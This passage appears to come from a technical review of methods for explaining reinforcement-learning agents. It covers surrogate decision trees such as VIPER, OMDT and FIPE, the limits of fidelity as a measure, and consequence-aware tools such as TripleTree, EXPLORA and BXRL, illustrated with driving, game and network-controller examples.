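CUSTARD found a smaller tree than VIPER for the first task and a better one for the second, a road with potholes where the maximum reward is 50. Its advantage on the road depended on the learning algorithm, since two other versions of CUSTARD scored 46.92 and 45.39. When the depth was limited, VIPER's tree was still trained to imitate an expert that weaves between potholes, and it did badly. CUSTARD used the safe lane when the tree was too small to avoid the potholes. Topin and colleagues designed this road so that cutting down the best large tree would not give the best small one, so the result shows that imitation can fail but not how often.

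*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) made a broader comparison. Its method, OMDT, describes the task and the permitted tree size as a single optimisation problem. A solver then searches for the tree with the highest return and, given enough time, proves that no better tree of that size exists. OMDT and VIPER were both limited to a depth of 3 and two hours of computing on 13 small tasks. VIPER imitated a perfect policy, so its errors cannot come from a poorly trained agent. In the table, 0 is the return of random actions and 1 is the return of the best policy of any size.

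| Task | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Over the 13 tasks, OMDT did better on eight, equally well on three and worse on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven. In the frozen lake tasks, the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. On the largest lake, VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy the perfect policy in an area its own small tree never reached, so it had too few left to avoid the holes on its actual route.

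VIPER fails on the XOR task for a different reason. The right action depends on two inputs together, and neither is informative by itself. CART, which VIPER uses to grow its trees, chooses one test at a time, so it has little to guide its first choice. This failure would occur even with perfect recordings.

A tree can also copy a policy perfectly if its size has no limit. For a three-dimensional navigation task, Vos and Verwer report that the program dtcontrol needed 68 tests to reproduce the best policy exactly, while OMDT achieved the same return with seven. The smaller tree is better for a reader who only wants a good policy, but it does not describe everything the original policy does.

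OMDT needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them, while VIPER needs only a simulator. Tic-tac-toe, the largest task in the comparison with 2,424 states, was too large for OMDT to beat VIPER within two hours. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) reduce the computing time in *SPOT* by splitting the problem into steps. Their method calculates the current tree's expected return from each state, finds the best tree given those values, and repeats. They report that it is about ten times faster than earlier methods. Each step has a provably optimal solution, but this alone doesn't prove that the final tree is the best of its size.

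*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) also cites a newer approach that significantly outperforms VIPER, especially when trees must be small. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to tasks with few inputs and poorly suited to continuous control. VIPER can produce a good policy for at least one continuous control task, since its half-cheetah tree earned 96% of its network's reward, but that tree's 9,757 nodes are too many for a person to read. SPOT does not remove the difficulty with continuous control, because it requires a finite list of states. For a driving agent whose inputs include exact positions and speeds, someone would first have to round those values into a manageable number of categories.

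## When does the tree describe a different policy from the agent's?

A tree that explains an agent should choose the same actions as the agent, for the same reasons. Researchers often report the tree's return instead, which can equal the agent's even if the two policies disagree in most states. High average fidelity, meaning that the tree usually chooses the agent's action, is better evidence. But the tree can still choose a different action in every state a user would ask about, or choose the same action by testing a feature the agent ignores.

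### Equal returns, different actions

Suppose a trip lasts 100 time steps and the driving agent earns a return of 80. The road is empty on 60 of these steps, where the Q-values of braking, holding and accelerating differ by at most 0.01. A tree that disagrees with the agent on all 60 steps and matches it on the other 40 has a fidelity of 40%. But each disagreement lowers the return by at most 0.01, so all 60 lower it by at most 0.6, and the tree earns at least 79.4.

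VIPER makes this kind of mismatch likely because it gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward. If each of the other 40 states has a weight of 5, the empty-road states have at most 0.6 of a total weight of 200.6, so they supply at most about 3 in every 1,000 training examples. A passenger who asks why the car slowed down on an empty road may find that the tree would have accelerated.

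As in the corridor example, a surrogate can agree with the agent more often than another surrogate does and still perform much worse. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted several kinds of surrogate to agents that land a simulated spacecraft. For one agent, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of the agent's return. Logistic regression, which computes a probability for each action from weighted sums of the inputs, agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. The surrogates learned only from states the agent had visited, so a few early mistakes may have led the tree into states it had not been trained on.

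Because of results like this, Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. But when a surrogate is meant to explain the agent, a return almost twice the agent's is a warning that the two policies differ in states where the choice of action matters.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods such as VIPER pursue return at the expense of fidelity. Their own method, FIPE, scores a tree by its return minus a penalty for disagreeing with the agent:

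score = return − η × (agent's probability − tree's probability)²

Both probabilities refer to the same action, and a larger η gives more weight to fidelity. FIPE fits a new tree after each round of data collection and keeps it only if it scores better than the previous one. It stores up to ten trees and ranks them using short test games.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods in the strategy game StarCraft II, using agents that control a team of soldiers in battles with three or eight units on each side. They also tried FIPE with two other kinds of surrogate. Nearest neighbours copies the action from the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine separates the actions with boundaries that can depend on several inputs at once.

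| Method and surrogate | Wins, 3 units | Fidelity, 3 units | Wins, 8 units | Fidelity, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 77.2% | 0.717 | 22.8% | 0.767 |
| VIPER, tree | 77.8% | 0.660 | 0.7% | 0.765 |
| FIPE, tree | 87.7% | 0.893 | 24.0% | 0.791 |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 94.4% | 0.923 | 64.3% | 0.774 |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 86.2% | 0.903 | 78.8% | 0.769 |

In the smaller battle, VIPER's tree won as often as DAgger's but matched the agent's actions less often, which is expected if VIPER gives little weight to states where the choice of action matters little. FIPE raised fidelity from 0.660 to 0.893 and won more games. Its advantage nearly disappears in the larger battle, where its tree is only 0.026 ahead of VIPER's. The table gives no margins of error.

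In the larger battle, fidelity is also a poor guide to performance. All five surrogates match the agent in 77% to 79% of states, but their win rates range from 0.7% to 78.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that VIPER discards too many examples of rare situations. Whatever the cause, VIPER's errors must have occurred in states where they lost games, while the support vector machine made about as many errors and usually won.

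### What an average hides

Suppose the driving agent brakes in 20 of 1,000 tested states. A tree that never brakes but matches the agent in the other 980 states has a fidelity of 98%. It is wrong every time the agent brakes, which is when a passenger is most likely to want an explanation. Reporting fidelity separately for each of the agent's actions would reveal the problem, with 0% for braking and 100% for the other actions.

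In an extreme case, Qian and colleagues used the A2C algorithm to train an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man, and the agent took the same action throughout the recorded games. Matching it was therefore trivial, and they rightly say that this comparison is uninformative.

Fidelity averaged over single states also makes a tree look better at predicting long sequences of actions than it is. If a tree has a fidelity of 95% and its errors are independent, the chance that it matches 100 successive actions is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. On average, the first mismatch comes at the 20th step. The tree would need a fidelity of about 99.3% to have an even chance of matching all 100 actions.

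However, errors are rarely independent. Suppose a tree fails only in heavy rain, which falls throughout 5 of 100 equally long trips. The tree could match the agent at every step of the other 95 trips and at no step of those five. Its fidelity would again be 95%. Researchers could tell these two trees apart by reporting the share of whole episodes that each tree matches, or the average number of steps before its first mismatch.

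Fidelity also depends on how much the test states differ from the training states. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, fitted trees to agents that play 13 Atari games. They varied how long the agent waited before it started to play, then trained the trees on episodes with waits of 0 to 24 steps and tested them on episodes with waits of 25 to 29 steps. They repeated the experiment with "sticky" actions, where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's new one.

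| Game | Fidelity on new episodes | Same test with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Seaquest | 99.0% | 72.6% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 66.9% |
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 98.5% |

For the first three games, someone who saw only the left column would greatly overestimate how well the tree describes the agent. Sieusahai and Guzdial think the drop comes from the greater variety of situations that sticky actions create. They take the high scores without sticky actions as evidence that the trees generalise. But in Space Invaders the tree scored only 78.9% on held-out parts of the training data and 99.5% on the new episodes, which should have been harder. Without random events, a game can follow almost the same course after waits of different lengths, so the new episodes may have been nearly identical to old ones.

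### Equal actions, different reasons

A surrogate with excellent fidelity can test the wrong input, as in the earlier example of two lanes that slow together. CART can even favour the wrong input. Suppose the agent's network brakes when the gap to the car ahead, in metres, is less than ten times the closing speed in metres per second. At that speed, the cars would collide within ten seconds. The agent also receives a signal for the other car's brake lights, which the network ignores. The recordings contain these six states:

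| Gap | Closing speed | Brake lights ahead | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | on | brake |
| 40 | 5 | on | brake |
| 10 | 2 | on | brake |
| 60 | 4 | off | hold |
| 30 | 2 | off | hold |
| 50 | 3 | off | hold |

The network's rule combines the gap and the closing speed, but each test in a CART tree compares only one input with a threshold. No such test on the gap or the closing speed separates braking from holding. A test on the brake lights separates them perfectly, so CART will split on the lights. The finished tree has only that test and reaches 100% fidelity on this data, but it is entirely wrong about what the network uses.

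More recordings of the same traffic would not help. DAgger lets the tree drive, which breaks up some correlations because the tree's mistakes lead to new situations. But it does not break the link between another car's slowing and its brake lights, because that link does not depend on who is driving behind the car.

The investigator has to change one input while keeping the others fixed, then run both the network and the tree. When the lights are switched off in the first state, to simulate a car with broken brake lights, the tree holds its speed while the network still brakes. When they are switched on in the fourth state, the tree brakes while the network holds its speed. These two trials show that the network's action does not depend on the lights in either state. To find out what it does depend on, the investigator must also vary the gap and the closing speed.

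An easier check, which needs no simulator, is to delete the brake lights from the data and fit another tree. If a slightly larger tree reaches the same fidelity using the gap and closing speed, the investigator can't tell from the recordings which inputs the network uses. When two inputs are exact copies of each other, CART's choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on column order or a random number, so two people could extract different explanations from the same agent and recordings.

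Sieusahai and Guzdial tried to test for this problem directly because they worried that their surrogate might give "the right answer for the wrong reason". They used an ensemble of 100 trees instead of the single tree and identified the on-screen objects that mattered most to its prediction. They then replaced those objects' properties, such as position and speed, with values from other states. This gave up to 800 altered versions of each state, and they chose the one that most reduced the ensemble's support for its original action. They did not use the agent to make this choice.

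When the researchers altered the inputs the surrogate relied on and gave the resulting states to the agent, it changed its action 72% of the time on average, ranging from 40.6% in Asterix to 94.6% in Ms. Pac-Man. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is better evidence than fidelity alone that the agent's actions depend on the same inputs as the surrogate's.

The test lacks a control, though. If equally large changes to randomly chosen objects also altered the agent's action 70% of the time, the 72% would not show that the objects the surrogate used were special. The test also counts any change of action as a success. A stricter test would check whether the agent switched to the action the surrogate predicted for the altered state. Because the test used 100 trees, its result may not hold for the single tree that a person would read.

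The same problem affects the use of trees to find faults in a network. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that takes a trained model and its training data and produces a tree and a report on how far to trust the model. The paper uses it to find shortcuts and spurious correlations that the model has learned. A tree that tests something irrelevant is a useful warning, but the network may not share the fault. An engineer who saw that the tree above tests the brake lights first would wrongly suspect the network of taking the same shortcut. Intervening on the network can confirm or reject the suspicion.

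### When trees fail to fit at all

Fiandrino and colleagues tried to imitate mobile-network controllers with trees, but the attempt failed at an earlier stage because the trees could not predict the actions reliably. The controllers divide radio capacity among three kinds of traffic, called slices, one each for fast broadband, large numbers of connected machines, and applications that cannot tolerate delay. For each slice, the controller sets how many blocks of capacity to reserve and which of three scheduling rules to use for sharing them among users.

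The controller receives a compressed version of the network measurements. The system takes ten readings of three quantities (transmission rate, packets sent and the amount of data waiting) for each slice, or 90 numbers in all. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, reduces these to nine. Fiandrino and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many trees, to predict the controller's action from those nine numbers.

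One paper tested two controllers under different traffic conditions and numbers of users. The decision trees' accuracy was 35.71%, 37.86% and 43.35% for the controller that favours high throughput, and 18.74%, 23.20% and 58.52% for the one that favours low delay. The paper concludes that the trees cannot explain how the controllers choose their actions.

A tree that tests compressed inputs would be hard to interpret even if it fit perfectly. Its tests would have the form "compressed number 4 is above 0.3", and a network engineer could not tell whether that meant long queues or slow transmission unless someone also explained the autoencoder. But compression alone doesn't explain the low accuracy, because the controller also chooses its actions from compressed numbers.

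The joint actions may account for more of the trees' error if a prediction counts as correct only when all the settings are right. The action can be treated as six choices, a capacity and a scheduling rule for each of three slices. If the errors were independent, 76% accuracy on each choice would give 0.76⁶, or about 19%, for the whole action, and 91% would give about 57%. The trees might therefore have predicted most individual settings fairly well. Separate scores for each setting would show whether they did.

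Randomness could also have limited the scores. The controllers were trained with proximal policy optimization, which normally produces a policy that outputs action probabilities. If the controllers sampled from these probabilities, no surrogate could predict every action. For example, if the driving agent braked with probability 0.7 in some state, even a perfect copy of its policy could predict at most 70% of its actions there on average.

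Without a chance baseline, we can't tell from the six accuracy figures how badly the trees failed. If a controller took the same action 60% of the time, an accuracy of 58.52% would be worse than always guessing that action. If it used 100 actions equally often, 18.74% would be almost 19 times the accuracy of random guessing. The figures also don't measure the effect of wrong predictions, and reserving 20 blocks instead of 21 may make little difference to users.

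Trees have worked better for network controllers that make simpler decisions. *EXPLORA* cites the success of Metis, a tool from *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019), on Pensieve, an agent that chooses the quality of streaming video. Pensieve makes one choice at a time, and its inputs are quantities an engineer would recognise, such as past download speeds and the amount of video already in the buffer. Metis converts Pensieve's network into a tree that operators can run instead. Metis's developers also used the tree to find and fix a problem in the system. Trustee's documentation also includes an application to Pensieve and a comparison with Metis.

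The contrast suggests that named inputs and a single choice make a tree more likely to fit, but the comparison is not controlled, because Pensieve also differs from the mobile-network controllers in its task and training. A researcher could separate the causes by training a mobile-network controller that takes uncompressed measurements and sets only one value, then adding the complications back one at a time. The fact that operators can run Metis's trees also does not prove that the trees have high fidelity.

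### Fidelity against readable size

A larger tree can usually match an agent more closely, but it is harder to read. For example, the braking rule based on ten times the closing speed is a diagonal line on a graph of gap against closing speed. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate the line with a staircase. If all gaps from 0 to 100 metres and all closing speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally common, a well-chosen tree with L leaves has a fidelity of 1 − 1/(2L), so halving the errors requires twice as many leaves.

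| Leaves | Fidelity | Chance of matching 100 actions in a row, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 99% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 90% |

A person can read a tree with ten leaves but can hardly read one with 500, even though the rule those 500 leaves approximate fits in one sentence. An oblique tree would need only one test for that rule, but oblique tests with many inputs are also hard to read.

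VIPER's results on Atari Pong show a similar pattern for performance. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of only 31 nodes to score 0, but going from 20 to the perfect 21 took 642 more nodes. A tree would probably have to be larger still if it also had to copy the agent's choices in states where actions are nearly tied and mistakes don't lower the score.

Pruning an oversized tree, by removing branches that add little, does not always work. Fiandrino and colleagues found that trees for agents with joint actions grew too large and generalised poorly once pruned. It would help if researchers reported fidelity at several tree sizes, because a single figure for the largest tree may describe a tree too large for anyone to read.

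The trade-off is worse for agents with continuous actions, such as the exact force on a steering wheel. A standard leaf holds one fixed value, so the tree can produce only as many different forces as it has leaves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that an agent balancing a pole on a cart applied smoothly changing forces, while its tree jumped rapidly between a few fixed levels. The tree's forces still rose and fell with the agent's in the same recorded states. A tree can therefore have a small average error and still control the system jerkily when the agent does so smoothly.

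*ORCAID* (2026) fits oblique rules to agents with continuous actions. It measures fidelity by the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the agent's, because two continuous values almost never match exactly. Its rules deviated less from the agents' actions than most of the other surrogates it tested did, and its models were smaller. Ordinary decision trees earned much less reward. This suggests that the form of the tests and leaves can matter as much as their number.

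### Images, text and open-ended actions

A tree that tests individual pixels isn't useful as an explanation, because "pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6" means nothing to a reader. Sieusahai and Guzdial therefore grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into objects and gave the tree each object's appearance, position and speed. In Breakout, the first three levels of the resulting tree mostly concern the paddle's position and movement, which a player can understand.

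The method depends on simple graphics. In Boxing, where moving arms keep creating new shapes, fidelity on new episodes was only 58.0%. Even in Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so the program treats them as a single new kind of object whenever they touch, and the tree then tests for an object that doesn't exist in the game.

Qian and colleagues use a neural network to do the grouping. It compresses each set of Atari frames into 16 numbers, which the tree then tests. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the path to an action checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then compares feature 7 with 1.97 and feature 11 with 20.08. This tree earned about the same return as its agent, and anyone can follow the path. But nobody knows what the features represent, so the path doesn't show whether the agent was chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. The researchers used a language model to turn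 the trees into prose, which is easier to read but can't tell readers what the features mean. They list finding meanings for the features as future work.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which trained the Ms. Pac-Man surrogates on 36 constructed points instead of all the visited states. Each point lay at the boundary between two groups of states and was labelled with the agent's action. The points cluster where the policy might switch between actions, but 36 examples leave most of the game unrepresented. The later version uses every recorded state.

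Text would need a similar conversion into named features. A tree could test whether a message contains a question or mentions a price, for example, but an agent that reads the whole message may respond to its tone or to something else the features omit. Sieusahai and Guzdial expect that tasks relying on natural language will need their own conversion, and that it will be non-trivial.

Open-ended actions, such as writing a reply or a computer program, are also difficult because each leaf has to hold an action. None of the 2025 and 2026 methods described here fits a tree to an agent that takes such actions. Qian and colleagues go up to 18 separate actions, in the game Road Runner, and mention language models only as future work. *ORCAID* and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* deal with continuous actions, which have infinitely many possible values, but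 these values are numerical, so the distance between two actions is easy to measure.

Two written replies have no such obvious distance between them. A researcher could sort replies into categories such as "answer", "refuse" and "ask for more information", then fit a tree to predict the category. The tree's fidelity would depend on how broad the categories were. With only these three, a tree could have a fidelity of 99% and still not predict what the agent would write.

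## Can explanations link actions to their consequences and to recurring behaviour?

Even a decision tree that matches the agent in every state shows only which action the agent takes. It doesn't show whether the gap widened after the car braked or what the agent did next. Each path through the tree also covers only one decision, so it can't reveal a habit such as braking too hard near cyclists. Researchers have tried to solve the first problem by recording what follows each action, and the second by defining a behaviour as a quantity to measure across many states. The records show what tends to happen after an action, but the action may not have caused it, and it may not be why the agent chose the action.

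### A graph of actions and their effects

Fiandrino and colleagues object that decision trees do not connect an action to its effect on the environment and then to the next action. This connection matters for their mobile-network controllers because the controllers' inputs are compressed, which makes it hard to trace an action back to the original measurements. The measurements that follow an action are easy to observe, so their system, EXPLORA, uses those instead.

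EXPLORA builds a graph while the controller runs. Each node is an action, which is one setting of capacity and scheduling rules for all three slices. The node stores the measurements recorded after that action, such as the bitrate of each slice. An edge joins two consecutive actions. The controller uses the measurements that follow one action to choose the next, so an edge represents a sequence of action, effect and next action. In a graph for the driving agent, the node for braking would store the gaps and speeds recorded just after each time the car braked, and an edge might lead from there to holding speed.

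Fiandrino and colleagues illustrate the process with three consecutive steps. In each step, broadband gets 36 blocks of capacity, connected machines get 3, and traffic that cannot tolerate delay gets 11.

| Step | Rule for broadband | Rule for machines | Rule for low delay | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waterfilling | Proportional fair | Proportional fair | First node |
| 2 | Proportional fair | Round robin | Waterfilling | Second node, and an edge to it |
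| 3 | Waterfilling | Proportional fair | Proportional fair | Edge back to the first node, which gains new measurements |

EXPLORA records the measurements 250 milliseconds after each action. The broadband bitrate rose between steps 2 and 3. The controller had changed only the scheduling rules, so the increase cannot have come from a change in capacity.

A full graph has too many nodes and edges to read, so EXPLORA sorts the transitions into four classes according to whether the controller changes only the rules, only the capacity, both or neither. It then fits a decision tree that predicts a transition's class from the changes in the measurements. Fiandrino and colleagues use this tree to summarise the recorded changes rather than to imitate the controller. They conclude that the controller that favours high throughput sustains throughput by changing only the rules and, to their surprise,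 reduces it by changing only the capacity.

The evidence does not fully support the phrase "to reduce it". The tree shows that throughput tended to fall after these transitions, not that the controller made them to lower throughput. The action may not even have caused the fall, because throughput also depends on how much data users request. Fiandrino and colleagues attribute some unexpected results for their low-delay controller to momentary changes in traffic. Similarly, the gap to the car ahead might widen after the driving agent brakes because the other car was already speeding up.

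A node also combines all the occasions on which the agent took a given action. If the car sometimes brakes for a red light and sometimes for a slow truck, the node for braking mixes the results of both. A passenger who asks what will happen after the car brakes this time gets an average over different situations.

### Adding consequences to the tree

Bewley and Lawry (2021) had already offered a different solution, TripleTree. They agree that a tree fitted only to actions leaves out too much, but they blame the data and the method for growing the tree, not trees in general. A recording of an agent also contains the rewards and the order of events. TripleTree uses these to calculate, for each recorded state, the return the agent went on to collect, which they call the value, and the change in the state by the next time step.

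Where CART considers only how well a test separates the actions, TripleTree chooses the test that does best on a weighted combination of three criteria:

quality = w₁ × (action mixing removed) + w₂ × (value variation removed) + w₃ × (state-change variation removed)

Each term is a share of the variation in the whole data set, and the user sets the weights. The table below reuses the ten driving states from the earlier CART example. Its first column of numbers is derived from those states, and the next two are invented.

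| First test | Action | Value | State change | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap under 30 metres | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Closing speed above 3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

CART would choose the test on the gap, while TripleTree with equal weights would choose the one on closing speed. Each leaf of the finished tree stores a predicted action, return and change in state. It also stores the probability that the agent will move next to each of the other leaves, and the average time this takes. A leaf for the driving agent might show that the car brakes, that its closing speed falls by 1 metre per second at each step, and that after two steps it usually reaches a leaf where it keeps a constant speed.

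TripleTree largely addresses the complaint about trees, because its leaves link a situation to an action, a change and the next action. It may also avoid the problem with compressed inputs, because it treats the agent as a black box and an engineer could fit it to the original network measurements. Bewley and Lawry did not test it on such a controller.

They tested it on a simulated vehicle that accelerates left or right along a straight road with a wall at each end. As trees grew to as many as 200 leaves, those that weighted actions, value and state changes equally came to predict actions and state changes almost as well as trees devoted to only one of them. Accuracy fell more for value. It also fell more in trees with about 50 to 100 leaves, so including consequences makes a small tree a worse guide to the agent's actions.

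The second test used an agent trained to land a spacecraft. Bewley and Lawry chose a tree with 450 leaves and examined it mostly through plots. The agent received more reward when it approached from the left. When it approached from the right, it flew a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. A tree fitted only to actions could not have shown how much reward each approach brought. The tree's predictions were less accurate than in the road test, especially its predictions of changes in the state.

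TripleTree can also join leaves into a simulated path, which Bewley and Lawry describe as realistic even if the agent never followed it. But the path can be unrealistic when the next leaf depends on where the agent came from. Suppose cars enter a junction leaf equally often from the north and the east, and those from the north always turn left while those from the east always turn right. The tree gives each turn a probability of 0.5, so it can produce a path in which a car from the north turns right, which never happens.

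Like EXPLORA's graph, the tree covers only what happens when the agent follows its own policy. TripleTree can predict that the agent would have chosen a different action at a lower speed, but not what a different action would have led to.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines an ordinary surrogate tree with a causal graph and a neural network. The tree supplies the conditions behind the current action, the graph links the action to rewards, and the network predicts a later action that the current one makes possible. From such an explanation, a passenger could learn that the car is braking so that it can change lanes behind a truck. The explanation's reliability depends on all three parts, and a wrong causal graph would give a wrong reason even if the car changed lanes as predicted.

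### What happened and what the agent expected

Recording what followed an action doesn't show what the agent learned to expect from it. An agent may brake because its Q-values overestimate the reward for braking, and the recorded outcomes would then be quite different from the ones that made braking look best.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show that Q-values alone are not enough, in general, to recover the outcome an agent expects. In their example, an agent can take either of two routes, and both end with a reward of 2. The Q-value of each first action is therefore 2, and so is the value of the starting state, whichever route the agent takes. These values give the total reward but don't record the route that leads to it. Running the agent would show which route it takes, but this may differ from what it learned to expect.

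One solution is to store more information during training. Whenever the algorithm updates a Q-value, it also updates a "belief map", which estimates how often the agent will visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these expected visits by their rewards and summing gives the Q-value. If a driving agent's belief map predicts 0.9 visits to a gap in the left lane, with a reward of 2 each, and 0.2 visits to a slow lane, with a reward of 1 each, the Q-value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.

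Yau and colleagues used the maps to examine a blackjack agent that stopped taking cards too early after training on a small, fixed set of recorded games. Its belief map overestimated the chance of going over 21, a mistake that simulated games would not have revealed because they follow the real odds. The map is guaranteed to match the Q-values when the agent stores both in tables that start at zero. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, although the method worked well in Yau and colleagues' experiments. The method has to run during training, so it can't explain an agent already trained without it.

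### States and actions as logical statements

EXPLORA's nodes contain exact settings, so reserving 36 blocks and reserving 37 are separate actions. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) replaces such numbers with short statements in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and their relations. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users has increased and is now in the highest quarter of the values seen so far, and toHigh(interference) means that interference has moved into the "high" category. *SYMBXRL* describes actions in the same way, then uses a graph to show how often one kind of action follows another.

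For the controller that divides radio capacity, this reduces the number of possible nodes from 31,752 in EXPLORA to 180. Duttagupta and colleagues used the statements to compare two versions of the controller, one rewarded mainly for broadband and the other mainly for low delay. The low-delay queues were only slightly shorter under the second version. They conclude that changing the weights in the reward was not enough to produce the intended difference.

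The statements are easier to read than raw numbers, but they lose detail. For the driving agent, dec(gap, Q1) would mean that the gap has shrunk and is now in the smallest quarter of the gaps seen. If that quarter runs from 0 to 20 metres, the statement covers gaps of both 2 and 19 metres, and the agent may act differently at each. Duttagupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing categories that suit the purpose of the explanation. They themselves judged how clear the explanations were.

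Logical notation can also make a pattern look like a rule. If the agent brakes in 95% of the states where dec(gap, Q1) is true, an engineer might read this as the rule "if the gap is small and shrinking, brake". The percentage measures only how often the agent brakes when the statement is true.

*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that receive forecasts. Its statements include a trend, so they can distinguish low throughput from high throughput that is about to drop. *SIA* also calculates an "influence score" for each measurement. The score is high if the agent's past actions in the measurement's current category differ clearly from the average over all the measurements, and if the current action fits that pattern. Calculating it takes under a millisecond because it uses stored counts and never runs the network on altered inputs. The brake lights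 in the earlier example could therefore get a high score because they were on whenever the agent braked, even though the network didn't use them.

### Why better performance does not prove the explanation

All three network tools can also steer the agent by replacing some of its actions. EXPLORA uses its graph to estimate the reward for the action the controller has proposed. In one version, if this estimate is below the average of recent rewards, the system looks at which actions have previously followed the last action and substitutes the one with the highest expected reward. SymbXRL, built by Duttagupta and colleagues, looks for similar past states and picks the action that earned the highest reward in those states.

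The table shows the reported gains. The antenna agent decides which of seven users a base station should serve at each moment.

| Tool | Agent | Quantity | Gain over the unsteered agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLORA | Radio capacity | Median bitrate | 4% |
| SymbXRL | Antenna scheduling | Median cumulative reward | 12% |
| Metis, same test as SymbXRL | Antenna scheduling | Median cumulative reward | 0.07% |
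| SIA | Radio capacity | Cumulative reward | 25.7% |
| EXPLORA, same test as SIA | Radio capacity | Cumulative reward | 1.8% |

The 4% and 12% gains come from different agents and measure different things, so they do not show that SymbXRL steers three times as well, though they may still matter to a network operator. SymbXRL also improved the reward under a requirement not to serve one particular user for about 500 time steps, whereas simply deleting that user from the agent's choices lowered it.

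But a tool can increase reward by finding better actions without explaining why the agent chose its own. Suppose the driving agent brakes on empty roads because of a quirk in its network. A program could correct the agent using a table of past rewards, which would show that accelerating earns more on those roads, even though the table would contain no information about the quirk.

A faithful explanation may produce no gain in reward. If an agent already takes the best action in every state, even a perfect account of its decisions cannot raise its reward. A tree that exactly copied an imperfect agent would earn the same reward as the agent. Metis turns an agent into a tree, so its gain of 0.07% is what one would expect from a good copy. Duttagupta and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that Metis may not fully capture what the agent has learned. That could be true, but confirming it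 would require comparing the tree's actions with the agent's.

The tools' developers also disagree about what counts as a consequence. Jabbari and colleagues separate measurements that the agent controls from those that change regardless of its actions. For the radio controller, they put bitrate and the amount of data waiting in the second group and forecast them, whereas EXPLORA records both as effects of the controller's actions. Both measurements probably depend on the controller and the traffic. If so, neither treatment is quite right, and some of the changes EXPLORA records as effects would have happened anyway.

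Redesigning an agent based on an explanation can provide better evidence than steering, because the explanation then has to identify a specific fault. Jabbari and colleagues studied an agent that chooses video quality using two lists of equal length, one of past and forecast bandwidth and the other of past and current throughput. They found that its choices were most closely related to throughput from two steps earlier, and attributed this to the mismatch between the lists. They then gave both lists the same time structure and trained a new agent. Its average bitrate was 9% higher than that of an agent without forecasts, compared with a gain of 1.8% for the faulty design.

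This supports the diagnosis but does not confirm it. The new agent also received forecasts of throughput and download delay, and its bandwidth forecasts came from a different model. Any of these changes could have raised the bitrate. A cleaner test would keep the forecasts the same and change only the layout of the lists.

### Behaviour as a number

A record of consequences still describes individual actions and what follows them. In *BXRL* (Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that people often want an explanation of a pattern of actions that recurs across many episodes. They looked at how three surveys of the field classify explanations and found none that lets a user specify a behaviour and ask why the agent has it.

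Their example is a music recommender with access to millions of songs that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. Each time, an explanation of the single action might correctly cite the listener's taste for 1980s rock. Nothing is wrong with the song itself, so the operators would notice a problem only when they counted how often it was played. An explanation of the whole policy would be too broad, because it would also cover all the other songs.

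Rachum and colleagues require a behaviour to consist of actions, to recur in different episodes, to come in degrees and to have a limited scope, such as certain states. They define a behaviour measure as any function from policies to numbers:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of all possible policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A larger m(π) means the policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. For the recommender, m(π) could be the average probability, over a fixed list of queries, of playing *The Final Countdown*. This would be about 0.1. The question "Why does it keep playing this song?" then becomes "Why is m(π) so high?"

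They give a similar measure for tailgating, the average probability that a car does not slow down in states where it is close to the vehicle ahead. Unnecessary hard braking needs a different list of states. Suppose the driving agent has separate actions for gentle and hard braking, and an investigator collects n states, s(1) to s(n), in which gentle braking would be enough. The measure is

m(π) = [π(brake hard | s(1)) + … + π(brake hard | s(n))] / n

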